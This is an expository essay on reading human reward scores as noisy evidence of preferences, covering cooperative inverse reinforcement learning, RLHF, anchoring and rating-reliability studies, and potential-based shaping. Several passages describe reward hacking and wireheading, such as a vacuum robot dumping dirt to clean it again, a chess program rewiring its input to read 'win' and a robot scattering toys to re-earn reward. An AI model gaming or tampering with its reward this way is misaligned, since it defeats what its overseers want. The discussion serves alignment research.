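# Reward Signals as Noisy Evidence of Human Preferences

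## Two ways to read a reward signal

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that grades what it did, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers more often. In a board game, the rules supply the number. For many other tasks, nobody can write a formula for success, so a person supplies it. Suppose someone watches a cleaning robot tidy a living room from start to finish. The robot carries a cup to the kitchen, vacuums the rug and pushes some toys under the sofa. The person scores the job 7 out of 10.

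In training, that 7 can be the goal itself, so that a good robot is by definition one that collects high scores. Or it can be a clue, perhaps a poor one, to how much the person values having the room in that condition. The same person might have given a 6 before lunch, or might have lowered the score because of the toys after a minute's thought.

### Steps, policies and returns

A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the cup and the robot are and how much dirt is on the rug. A *transition* is one step of experience, made up of a state, the action the robot takes in it, and the state that follows. For example, the cup is on the floor, the robot closes its gripper, and the cup is then in the gripper. A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions, such as the whole cleaning session. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes that rule.

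A *reward function* assigns a number to each transition. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If three steps earn 2, 0 and 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the return is 2 + 0 + 0.81 × 5, or 6.05. A textbook learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all chance outcomes. Many learners also keep an estimate of the future return from each state, called the *value function*.

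A designer can fit the person's single 7 into this scheme by attaching it to the last transition and putting zeros on all the earlier ones, or by treating it as a report on the return of the whole session. Without discounting, both give the same total.

### The signal as target and the signal as evidence

In the textbook picture, the reward arrives from outside and the learner maximises it. This picture rests on the reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal". The word "received" ties the goal to the numbers that reach the learner, not to the state of the world. Bowling and colleagues look for the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than affirming or rejecting it outright.

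A reward signal can be read in two ways, which a commenter posting as paul dfr named *constitutive* and *evidential* in a discussion under *Reward Function Design*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. On the constitutive reading, the learner's goal is to maximise the signal itself. On the evidential reading, the goal is to maximise a quantity that the learner cannot observe, and the signal carries information about it. When a person gives the scores, that hidden quantity is the *true reward*, the number that would correctly express how much the person values a transition or an outcome, if such a number exists.

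The comment also offers a minimal formula for the evidential case:

$$r = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each score is the true reward $\theta$ plus an error $\varepsilon$, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the tidy room is really worth 6.4 to the person and $\sigma$ is 1, about two thirds of the scores will fall between 5.4 and 7.4. Textbook reinforcement learning is the special case where $\sigma$ is zero and the learner's model assumes this. Every score then equals the true reward, so the learner has nothing left to infer, and maximising the signal is the same as maximising what the person values.

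de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk apparently by the same person as the comment, states this in a more general form. A hidden parameter fixes the value of every transition, and the learner sees only observations whose probabilities depend on that parameter. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, is what remains when one number both teaches the learner and serves as its target. The talk is about human and animal minds, with a mouse and some cheese where a rater and a robot would be, but the mathematics carries over.

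A fair objection is that textbook methods already tolerate random rewards. Suppose the person gives 6 to one tidy room and 8 to another just like it. On the constitutive reading, these are two draws of a random reward with a mean somewhere near 7, and neither is an error, because there is no underlying value for them to misreport. On the evidential reading, they are two imperfect reports of one value. If the errors average to zero, a learner with enough scores reaches the same estimate on both readings. de Font-Reaulx makes this point about temporal-difference learning, a standard method that moves the value estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. It converges on the correct values if the signal equals the true reward *on average* at each step, at least for a learner that stores a separate estimate for every state. The learner doesn't need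 to reason explicitly about error. The method fails to converge on the correct values when the signal is systematically wrong, as when the true target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar.

When scores are plentiful and their errors cancel, the choice of reading hardly affects what the robot learns. The choice has practical consequences when the errors are mostly in the same direction, when scores are so few that a single careless 9 has a large effect, or when the robot can influence the score. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes an old example from a standard AI textbook, in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. On the constitutive reading that robot is a complete success, whereas on the evidential reading its rewards have stopped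 being good evidence of what its owner wants.

Some researchers reject the choice between the two readings. In reply to the comment, Byrnes wrote that a reward function is whatever function occupies a particular slot in the learning algorithm. How the trained system relates to that function, he added, is a separate question whose answer varies by algorithm. *Reward is not the optimization target* proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". When a person presses a reward button as a robot puts trash in a can, the press reinforces whatever computation was going on at the time, which may have been about trash and cans rather than the button. Alex Turner, who writes as turntrout, likens reward signals to a learning rate set separately for each piece of data.

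This objection narrows the distinction but does not refute it. "Constitutive" and "evidential" describe how a designer sets up the learning problem, specifically which quantity the algorithm estimates and maximises. We cannot predict from them what goals a neural network will have after a million scores. The evidential reading is also not yet common in engineering practice. When Byrnes asked for an algorithm of each type, paul dfr offered standard temporal-difference learning as constitutive but knew of no well-known algorithm that fitted the evidential description well. The closest candidates were cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian methods that would first need adapting.

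### Where the evidential reading comes from

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea of treating reward as evidence to the "value learning" that Dewey proposed in 2011. A value learner tries to bring about states of the world that score highly under a utility function, which it does not know at the outset and must learn from what it observes. The designer no longer has to write down the utility function but must still specify how observations count as evidence about it, and the same is true of every later version of the idea.

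Everitt and Hutter treat the reward signal itself as the evidence. In their model, a person looks at the state of the world and emits a number exactly equal to that state's true utility. The agent receives that number unless it has interfered with its own sensor, so error enters only through tampering. Instead of winning games, for instance, a chess program could rewire its input to always read "win", a failure known as wireheading. If an agent uses rewards as evidence of utility but has no further restriction on its actions, it values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, because it assumes each reward it receives is accurate. The protection against wireheading comes from an added constraint on what the agent may do.

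In the same year, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues widened the evidence from scores to anything a person does. They built on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Taken literally, that method would lead a robot that watches someone make coffee to seek coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward. The human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines this reward, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as the human acts.

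Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human wants paperclips and staples in some proportion, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on paperclips. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot sees the choice and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Ninety paperclips are worth 90$\theta$, ninety staples are worth 90(1 − $\theta$), and the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. The robot should therefore make the mixed batch when its average estimate of $\theta$ lies between about 0.44 and 0.56, only staples when the estimate is lower, and only paperclips when it is higher. The robot is not given a reward to maximise, so if the human makes two paperclips, they are useful to it as evidence about $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that, more generally, the robot can play optimally by remembering only the current state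 and its current belief about $\theta$.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of that paper, applied the idea to reward signals. In conference slides, Russell (2017) called the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning wrong because "reward signals are not actual rewards". He described a reward signal as a human action that provides information about the true reward, so a robot that hijacks the signal only loses information. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) builds a wider programme on the same idea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. By that standard, the 7 for the living room is a piece of human behaviour, like a sigh or fetching the toys back out from under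 the sofa.

The work in this history mostly leaves out human misjudgment. Everitt and Hutter's scorer is exact, and the human in the cooperative game observes $\theta$ directly. Some earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning did allow for people who act only approximately in line with their own reward. But the idea that someone might hold a preference, see the outcome, and still put the wrong number on it needs separate support. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, list the possibility that the human may be unable to quantify the true reward accurately as one of two major flaws in standard reinforcement learning. The slides only assert this, and whether it is true is an empirical question.

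### How RLHF collects feedback

The most familiar use of human scoring is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual procedure for language models. Crowdworkers compare pairs of responses, and developers pool the choices and fit a *reward model* to them, typically a neural network that can then rate any piece of text. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn high ratings. In early work in 2019, people chose among four responses at a time, and pairs came later. The usual feedback is therefore ordinal, since the choices show only which item is better, and the Bradley-Terry model converts them into numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues,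 2023) also lists full rankings, numerical scores, corrections, advice on actions, comments in ordinary language and implicit feedback. RLHF involves both readings of a reward signal. While developers fit the reward model, the human choices are evidence about a hidden quantity. Once they start training the language model, the reward model's output becomes the target, errors included. Lambert and colleagues choose the term "reward model" because it describes an optimisation target better than it describes an accurate picture of human values.

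### Three claims

The argument for treating scores as evidence comes down to three claims.

1. People report reward inaccurately even for outcomes they have seen in full.
2. A learner should therefore infer the true reward from the reports and not maximise the reports themselves.
3. The inference works only under assumptions that someone has to state and defend.

The claim about inaccuracy is narrower than the common complaint that human raters miss things. A rater who never looks under the sofa will overrate the room, and a better view would fix that. But the person in the running example watched the robot push the toys under the sofa. If the score is still off, the error comes from turning an experience into a number, and more information about the room will not correct it.

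Inaccurate scores are not enough reason for a learner to infer the true reward. Temporal-difference learning does not represent error in the scores, but it can average that error out if there are enough scores and the errors cancel. Inference also requires the designer to supply a prior over possible rewards and a model of how people produce scores, and either can be wrong. The case for inference therefore depends on situations where plain averaging does badly.

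De Font-Reaulx names two assumptions for a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule: its model of how signals arise must be correctly specified, and the evidence must not be systematically misleading. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows why such conditions matter by studying learners whose reward depends on a state they cannot perceive. Ordinary reinforcement learning is again a special case, because a designer can always include the reward in what the learner observes. If the designer does not do this, the problem is in general unlearnable, even when there are no traps, which are mistakes a learner can never recover from. Lambert and colleagues add an assumption that RLHF took from older theories of utility: that all preferences can be quantified and measured. If that is false of the person in the living room, the 7 may not be a noisy report of any number.

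## How accurately people can put numbers on what they have experienced

Psychologists have studied for decades how people turn an experience into a number, mostly using tones, lines and unpleasant noises. More recently, engineers have studied how people do this when rating the output of machines. People are inaccurate, but how inaccurate depends heavily on what they are judging and how they are asked.

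Four kinds of error can turn an 8 for the living room into a 7. The first is random inconsistency, where a person watches the same cleaning session on two days and gives it an 8 and then a 7 for no identifiable reason. The second is drift with recent items, where the score depends partly on the session the person watched just before. The third is personal use of the scale, where the rater has a habit such as never going above 8. The fourth is anchoring, where the score shifts towards a number the person encountered before scoring, for example if a neighbour said that these robots usually get a 5.

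Averaging many scores reliably reduces only random inconsistency. Shuffling the order of the sessions makes drift behave much like random error, so it mostly averages out too. A personal habit or an anchor can shift a whole batch of scores in the same direction, and averaging the batch doesn't remove that shift. The shift may have little effect on a comparison between two items in the batch, though, because it moves both scores.

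### Naming a magnitude

The simplest test of whether people can put numbers on experience uses questions with a right answer. In *absolute identification*, an experimenter takes stimuli that differ in only one respect, such as ten tones of rising loudness, and numbers them in order. A participant hears one tone at a time and gives its number. The experimenter usually then reveals the correct number, which is more help than a person scoring a robot gets.

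*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews several decades of these experiments. People do surprisingly badly. They can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when those are the only two in the experiment, but confuse the same two when they have to name them from a larger set.

Researchers measure performance in bits, a unit of information. Someone who can name equally common stimuli without error transmits one bit if there are two stimuli, two bits if there are four, and three bits if there are eight. For the pitch of a tone, different studies put the limit between 1.6 and 2.3 bits, equivalent to naming three to five tones perfectly. The limit is 1.7 bits, or about three levels, for saltiness and sweetness, and 1.5 bits for the strength of a smell. People often do better with things they see, reaching 2.4 to 3.0 bits for the length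 of a line and 3.1 to 3.5 for hue. The highest figure in the review is 4.5 bits, for the angle of a line, but another study of angles found only 2.8 to 3.3. Using a ten-point scale perfectly would take 3.3 bits if every point were equally common.

Spreading the stimuli further apart hardly improves accuracy once people can tell neighbouring stimuli apart. In one experiment the tones ran from 420 to 563 hertz in the narrowest set and from 363 to 652 hertz in the widest, and people made nearly the same pattern of errors with both. Practice usually improves accuracy slightly. People are most accurate at the two ends of the range and least accurate in the middle, partly because at the ends they can err in only one direction.

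The errors also depend on what came before. People judge the current stimulus to be closer to the previous one than it really is, and slightly further from the ones before that. Stewart and colleagues know of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this kind. The bias towards the previous item also appears in magnitude estimation, where people choose their own numbers for how strong something seems. If it also appears when people rate robots' work, a mediocre living room will score higher after a superb one than after a filthy one, though many people would expect the opposite. In one experiment without stimuli, people just guessed, and their guesses still drifted towards the number that the experimenter had just announced as correct.

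To explain all this, Stewart and colleagues propose that people judge the difference between the current tone and the last one, then add it to the last tone's correct number, rather than keeping a lasting memory of how loud each numbered tone is. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one seems two steps louder, they answer 6. An earlier theory by Laming, which also relied on differences, allowed only five possible judgements, from "much less than" to "much more than" the previous stimulus. Five outcomes can carry at most about 2.3 bits, close to the measured limit for tones. The idea that people judge differences also fits an experiment in which they confused neighbouring tones less when each tone was close in loudness to the one before.

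*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) tested this explanation with eight line lengths and found evidence against it. People did the standard naming task and a second task, in which they reported the size of the jump from the previous line to the current one. They were poor at reporting jumps, which counts against a theory in which they judge a jump every time they name a line. The jump sizes they reported well were also not the ones that went with accurate naming. Naming results were much more like those from a matching task, in which people picked from a circle of eight lines the one equal to a line in the centre. In both tasks, people were faster and more accurate near the ends of the range, and they confused the same lines. Guest and colleagues conclude that people more likely compare each stimulus with remembered examples, so memory for absolute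 magnitudes plays a part.

People perform poorly whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters for designing a scoring task. If people judge each item only against the last one, a rater who is never corrected has little to go on except the previous session and the number they gave it. If people compare items with remembered examples, giving them good examples should help.

It is less certain how far these limits apply to reward. The tones in these experiments vary in one respect, while a tidied room varies in dozens, and the extra cues might let a person distinguish more grades of tidiness. But the person also has to decide how much toys under the sofa should count against a clean rug, and judging tones requires no such weighing. The identification experiments show that people can fully perceive a difference and still give numbers that don't reflect it, but they don't measure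 how people report what they value.

### Pricing an unpleasant sound

Experiments on prices test valuation more directly. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an irrelevant number would affect what people charged for an experience they had already had. In the second of their six experiments, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mostly students, listened through headphones to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream, similar to a broadcast warning signal. One group considered whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, a second group considered the same question for 50 cents, and a third group got no such question.

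Each participant then completed nine trials. On each trial they learned how long the next sound would last (10, 30 or 60 seconds) and named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it. A computer then drew a random price between 5 cents and a dollar. If that price was higher than the participant's, they heard the sound and received the computer's price. If it was lower, they heard no sound and received no money.

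Under this procedure, people do best by stating the lowest payment they would truly accept. Suppose someone would put up with the sound for 40 cents but asks for 60. If the computer draws 50, they miss a deal they would have liked. If they ask for 20 and the computer draws 30, they have to hear the sound for less than they would willingly accept. The experimenters explained this to the participants, showed them all the same distribution of computer prices, and had the computer question any answer that conflicted with whether the participant would accept 5 cents more or less.

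The anchor still had a large effect. The average price was 59.60 cents in the 50-cent group, about 50% higher than the 39.82 cents in the 10-cent group. The group without an anchor averaged 43.87 cents, which was not significantly different from the 10-cent group. People with the high anchor priced themselves out of more trials and earned $1.53 on average, compared with $2.16 for those with the low anchor. The groups' prices showed no sign of converging over the nine trials, although everyone knew the sound well by then.

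People still asked for more money when the sound was longer. The average price was 28.35 cents for 10 seconds, 48.69 for 30 seconds and 66.25 for a minute, and the ratios between these prices were about the same in every group. The anchor shifted the average price by about as much as lengthening the sound from 10 to 30 seconds did. A researcher who saw only one person's nine answers would find a sensible pattern but could not tell that the answers were all too high or too low.

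An experimenter who mentions 50 cents might seem to be hinting at what the sound is worth, or at how dangerous it is. To avoid this, Ariely and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 90 students, in which the anchor was the first three digits of each student's own social security number, read as dollars and cents. They also scaled up the sounds and the payments tenfold. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those with numbers above it asked for $5.76.

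The order of the sounds mattered in this experiment too. Some people priced the 100-second sound first and worked upwards, and others started with the 600-second sound and worked downwards. Both groups priced the same 300-second sound in the middle trial, but those working upwards wanted $5.56 for it and those working downwards wanted $3.65. People seem to have used their first price as a base and adjusted it in the right direction for each new sound. A fifth experiment supports this interpretation, since an anchor before the first sound still influenced the price of the third sound more than a later, opposite anchor did.

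At the end of the third experiment, the students also ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or dropping an ice cream. On average they ranked the sound second, just behind missing the bus, and the anchor made no detectable difference to the rankings. The students apparently knew quite well how bad the sound was compared with other annoyances, even though an arbitrary number had changed the prices they put on it. Ariely and colleagues take the prices as evidence that people had no ready-made value for the sound. A weaker interpretation is that they had one but translated it badly into money.

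### Replications of the anchoring result

The economists Maniadis, Tufano and List reran the second experiment and reported in 2014 that it failed to replicate. The 50-cent anchor raised prices by 28.57% over the 10-cent anchor, which they calculated was about half the original effect. The p-value was 0.253, so a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if anchors had no effect.

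The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson responded to the paper before it appeared in print, in a post on the blog Data Colada titled *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013). They argued that the replication was too imprecise to count against the original. The anchoring effect fell from 0.94 to 0.26 standard deviations, but the confidence interval around the new figure extended up to 0.64, which is conventionally a sizeable effect. Nearly half the prices in the replication were 10 cents or less. Prices that low have little room to fall, and if an anchor doubles someone's price from 3 to 6 cents, rounding to the nearest 5 cents hides the change. The effect of duration was also smaller in the replication, and the size of the anchoring effect relative to the duration effect was similar in both studies.

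This defence seems right about the statistics, but it doesn't restore the original estimate. The replication is compatible with both no effect and a large one, so it mainly adds uncertainty about the size of the effect.

*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports much more data on a related question, how much people will pay for goods such as keyboards, dinners and chocolates. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis had found no significant anchoring effect for any of six products, whereas Ariely and colleagues had earlier found one for all six of theirs. Yoon and colleagues varied the procedures that might explain the disagreement, including whether the anchor came from a social security number or a random draw and whether the study took place in a classroom or a laboratory, but none of these changes made a significant difference.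 In one of their experiments, each extra dollar in the anchor raised the amount people would pay by about 26 cents, even when they recalled what they had paid for similar things before.

Across five studies and 30 products, the average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27. Yoon and colleagues found this smaller than in the 2003 original but still large enough to matter economically, with the 2012 study as the one exception. Anchors had more effect when they fell within the range of prices people found plausible. The studies are good evidence that anchors affect valuation, but because they tested buying prices for everyday products, they are only indirect evidence about how people value an experience they have just had.

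The broadest evidence comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects on all kinds of numerical judgement. Its overall estimate is 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect that remains large after correction for publication bias. The effect tends to be smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, when the anchor and the answer are on different dimensions, or when people have an incentive to be accurate. These findings suggest a modest effect in the social security experiment, which combined a nearly random anchor with real money, so the original figures may well be too high.

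The later work casts more doubt on the size of the 2003 result than on its direction. It also suggests that an arbitrary number on the wall probably has little effect on scores, but that a previous rater's score, a slider that starts at 5 or an instruction that "most sessions earn a 7" is a concern. These anchors are on the same scale as the answer and look informative, and raters rarely have money at stake when they answer.

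### Scores against comparisons

If people are bad at absolute numbers and good at relative ones, as both the tones and the sounds suggest, it might be better to ask only for comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to pick the item with the larger value in each pair.

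Shah and colleagues turned the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both kinds of answer the same way. If someone estimated one circle at 30% of its box and the next at 20%, that counted as choosing the first. Ties counted as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. For the other two, taglines and search results, they counted how often people disagreed with one another.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
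|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating taglines for a product | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating the area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
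| Rating the relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster than scoring in every task. With city distances, the order implied by people's numbers was right barely more often than chance, while people who compared the distances directly were right 83% of the time. If people compared two things by first giving each a number in their heads, direct comparison should have no such advantage. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing and scoring are different mental processes.

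The table is weaker evidence about reward than it looks. The tagline and search-result tasks, in which people give opinions, are the most like scoring a robot, and their gaps are only two and five percentage points. The "error" in those two tasks also includes differences of taste. The big gaps come from estimating quantities in units such as miles and hertz, which many people have little practice doing. Some of the time saved may come from giving one answer per pair instead of one per item.

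A single comparison shows only which of two rooms is better, while scores out of 100 could in principle also show by how much. So comparisons can lead to a worse estimate even when each one is more accurate than a score. Shah and colleagues worked out when this happens under simple assumptions. There are $d$ items with true qualities $w_1, \dots, w_d$. A score for item $j$ is $w_j$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison favours item $i$ over item $j$ when $w_i - w_j$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ is positive. People give $n$ answers in total, spread evenly over the items if they are scoring or over the pairs if they are comparing.

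The theorem concerns the *minimax risk*, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case. Per item, and for large enough $n$, it is

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, where item quality ranges from $-B$ to $B$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $\kappa$ is the chance that a comparison between the best and worst possible items comes out right, multiplied by the chance that it comes out wrong.

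Both risks scale as $d/n$, so collecting more answers improves both methods without changing which has the lower risk. That depends on the noise levels, and comparisons have the lower risk if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores.

The theorem doesn't locate the crossover precisely, because its two bounds for comparisons are far apart. Suppose $\sigma_o$ equals $2B$, so that the best item beats the worst 84% of the time and $\kappa$ is about 0.13. Then comparisons are certain to do better only if scores are more than about 17 times as noisy as comparisons, and scores are certain to do better only if they are less than about a hundredth as noisy. The upper bound also becomes very large when comparisons have almost no noise, because someone who always prefers the tidy room to the messy one gives no hint of how much better it is.

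The noise in both models is independent and averages to zero, so the theorem covers random inconsistency but not drift, anchoring or differences in how people use the scale. These problems distort scores more than comparisons made by the same person, so the theorem, if anything, makes scores look better than they are.

When Shah and colleagues reanalyzed their data, the results were mixed, roughly as one would expect from the theorem. They repeatedly drew five people who had scored the items and five who had compared them, and estimated the true values from each group after rescaling them to a common range. For city distances, where scoring had been much noisier, the squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, where the noise was similar, scores had a slightly lower error, at 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons had the lower error for piano notes, but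 the difference was much smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the *order* of the items better in all three tasks.

They advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing which kind to use. This is hard to do with preferences, because nobody can look up how much the person really values the living room. The nearest substitute is to check whether people agree with themselves and with each other.

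### When ratings do as well

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested how consistently people judge machine translations. Sixteen university students rated German-to-English translations of talks on a five-point scale. Fourteen others chose between two translations of the same sentence and could say they had no preference. Of the 800 different translations, 200 appeared twice so that each person's answers could be compared with their earlier ones.

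They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between raters was low for both methods, at 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Raters' agreement with themselves averaged 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices, but with so few raters, the difference between methods was not statistically significant.

The self-agreement figures are the most direct evidence here for random inconsistency. Two people who disagree about a translation may have different standards. But fluent readers who saw the same sentence and translation again gave a different rating often enough that average self-agreement was only 0.40, and neither missing information nor differences between people can explain this. Some of the inconsistency could be drift, since different translations came before the repeat.

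Personal use of the scale was easier to correct. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\text{rating} - \text{rater's mean}}{\text{rater's standard deviation}}$$

Standardising turns a 4.5 from a generous rater, who averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, into +1. A 3.5 from a strict rater, who averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1, also becomes +1. Standardising ratings this way raised agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28, the best result for any method before the researchers dropped any raters or items. The correction assumes that raters saw work of similar quality. If one person happened to get the worst robot sessions, it would hide how bad those sessions were.

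Dropping inconsistent raters helped much more. The eight most self-consistent raters reached an agreement of 0.51 with standardised ratings, while the five most self-consistent people in the comparison group reached 0.39. When the translations that people disagreed about most were dropped instead, comparisons did slightly better than ratings, at 0.35 against 0.32. With groups this small, the safest conclusion is that neither method is clearly more reliable.

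The two groups also struggled with different things. Raters found it hard to weigh different types of error against each other and to score a long sentence with one serious mistake. People comparing translations found it hard to choose between two that were similar or similarly bad, and a tie didn't show whether both were good or both were terrible. On a scale where 10 meant very easy, participants put the comparison task at 5.7 and the rating task at 4.8.

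Scores probably did better here than on Mechanical Turk partly because of the scale. Choosing among five labelled points requires little more than the two or three bits of information that people can manage in identification experiments, whereas guessing a distance in miles requires far more. The studies also measured different things. Shah and colleagues mostly counted errors against a known truth, while Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because people who have all seen the same anchor may give scores that agree very well and are all too high.

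Reliability affected what a machine could learn. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the standardised ratings and another on the choices, fitting the second with the Bradley-Terry model. The model trained on ratings ranked translations more accurately, as measured against human reference translations. It was built from ratings of only 800 translations, yet using it to train the translation system improved the output by more than one point of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. An earlier attempt using 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site had failed. The researchers blamed unreliable ratings, because the same learning methods worked with simulated feedback.

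Developers have since moved towards comparisons, with less evidence than one might expect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) points out that well-known work on training language models and summarisers from pairwise choices had not evaluated how reliable those choices were. Other methods fall between numerical ratings and plain choices. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot trajectory to another. The robot learned better from the slider than from plain choices, although people found plain choices slightly easier.

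A scoring task can also have some of the advantages of comparison. The interface in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows each new trajectory next to four that the user has already scored, along with their scores. Two have predicted returns close to the new trajectory's, and the other two involve similar movements. Users can revise the old scores or skip a trajectory that is too hard to judge. In a small trial on a simulated button-pressing task, about 300 scores were enough to train a good policy.

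Reference examples of this kind should reduce drift, because the person no longer relies on memory of the last item. They may also strengthen the effect of the first few scores. In the sound experiments, people kept their later prices consistent with their first one, but that consistency didn't make the prices right. A user who carelessly gave their first session a 9 will now see that 9 beside similar sessions, and unless they go back and change it, they are likely to give those sessions similar scores.

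## Why a single transition is hard to score

People who rate sounds, translations or robot trajectories judge something complete. Reinforcement learning uses a reward for each transition, so a designer might instead ask the person to score the cleaning session step by step. This is harder than scoring the whole session, even though each step is short and the person can see all of it. Besides the usual difficulty of putting a number on an experience, the person has to decide what the number for one step should measure, and there are several reasonable answers.

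### Many rewards for one preference

Suppose the robot puts the toys away in two steps. It gathers them into a pile, then lifts the pile into the toy box. The person cares only that the toys end up in the box, and values that at 10. The obvious rewards for the two steps are 0 and 10, but 6 and 4 express the same preference because they also add up to 10.

The 6 has to work like an advance, which the robot must pay back if it doesn't finish. If the robot makes the pile and then abandons it, the abandoning step has to score −6, so that the total is zero as before. If it scatters the pile again, that step also has to score −6. The general rule for such changes is *potential-based shaping*:

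$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $R$ is the original reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$ is the *potential*, a number that the designer attaches to each state. It can take any value, except that it must be zero where the task ends. In the example, the potential is 0 at the start and 6 once there is a pile. Without discounting, the first step earns 0 + 6 − 0 = 6 and the second earns 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the rewards become 5.4 and 4, and the return is 9, the same as for the rewards (0, 10) with that discount.

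The rule works because the potentials cancel when we add up a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential at the end is zero, so the total reward of every trajectory from the same starting state changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, no other kind of change is guaranteed to keep the best policy the best unless the designer knows more about the task.

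*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner inferring rewards could not tell (0, 10) from (6, 4), even if it knew the exact return of every possible trajectory from the initial state. Unlimited noisy comparisons between whole trajectories leave the same ambiguity. This is harmless if the only aim is to find the best policy, since it is the same for all the candidate rewards.

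The ambiguity matters to a person scoring the first step, because their preference about the toys doesn't determine whether the pile deserves 0 or 6. Two raters may want the same thing and still give those different scores. A third may give 6 for the pile and then 10 for the box. Each score is fine by itself, but the combination may be a mistake, because unless the rater penalises scattering, a robot can earn 6 repeatedly by scattering the toys and piling them up again.

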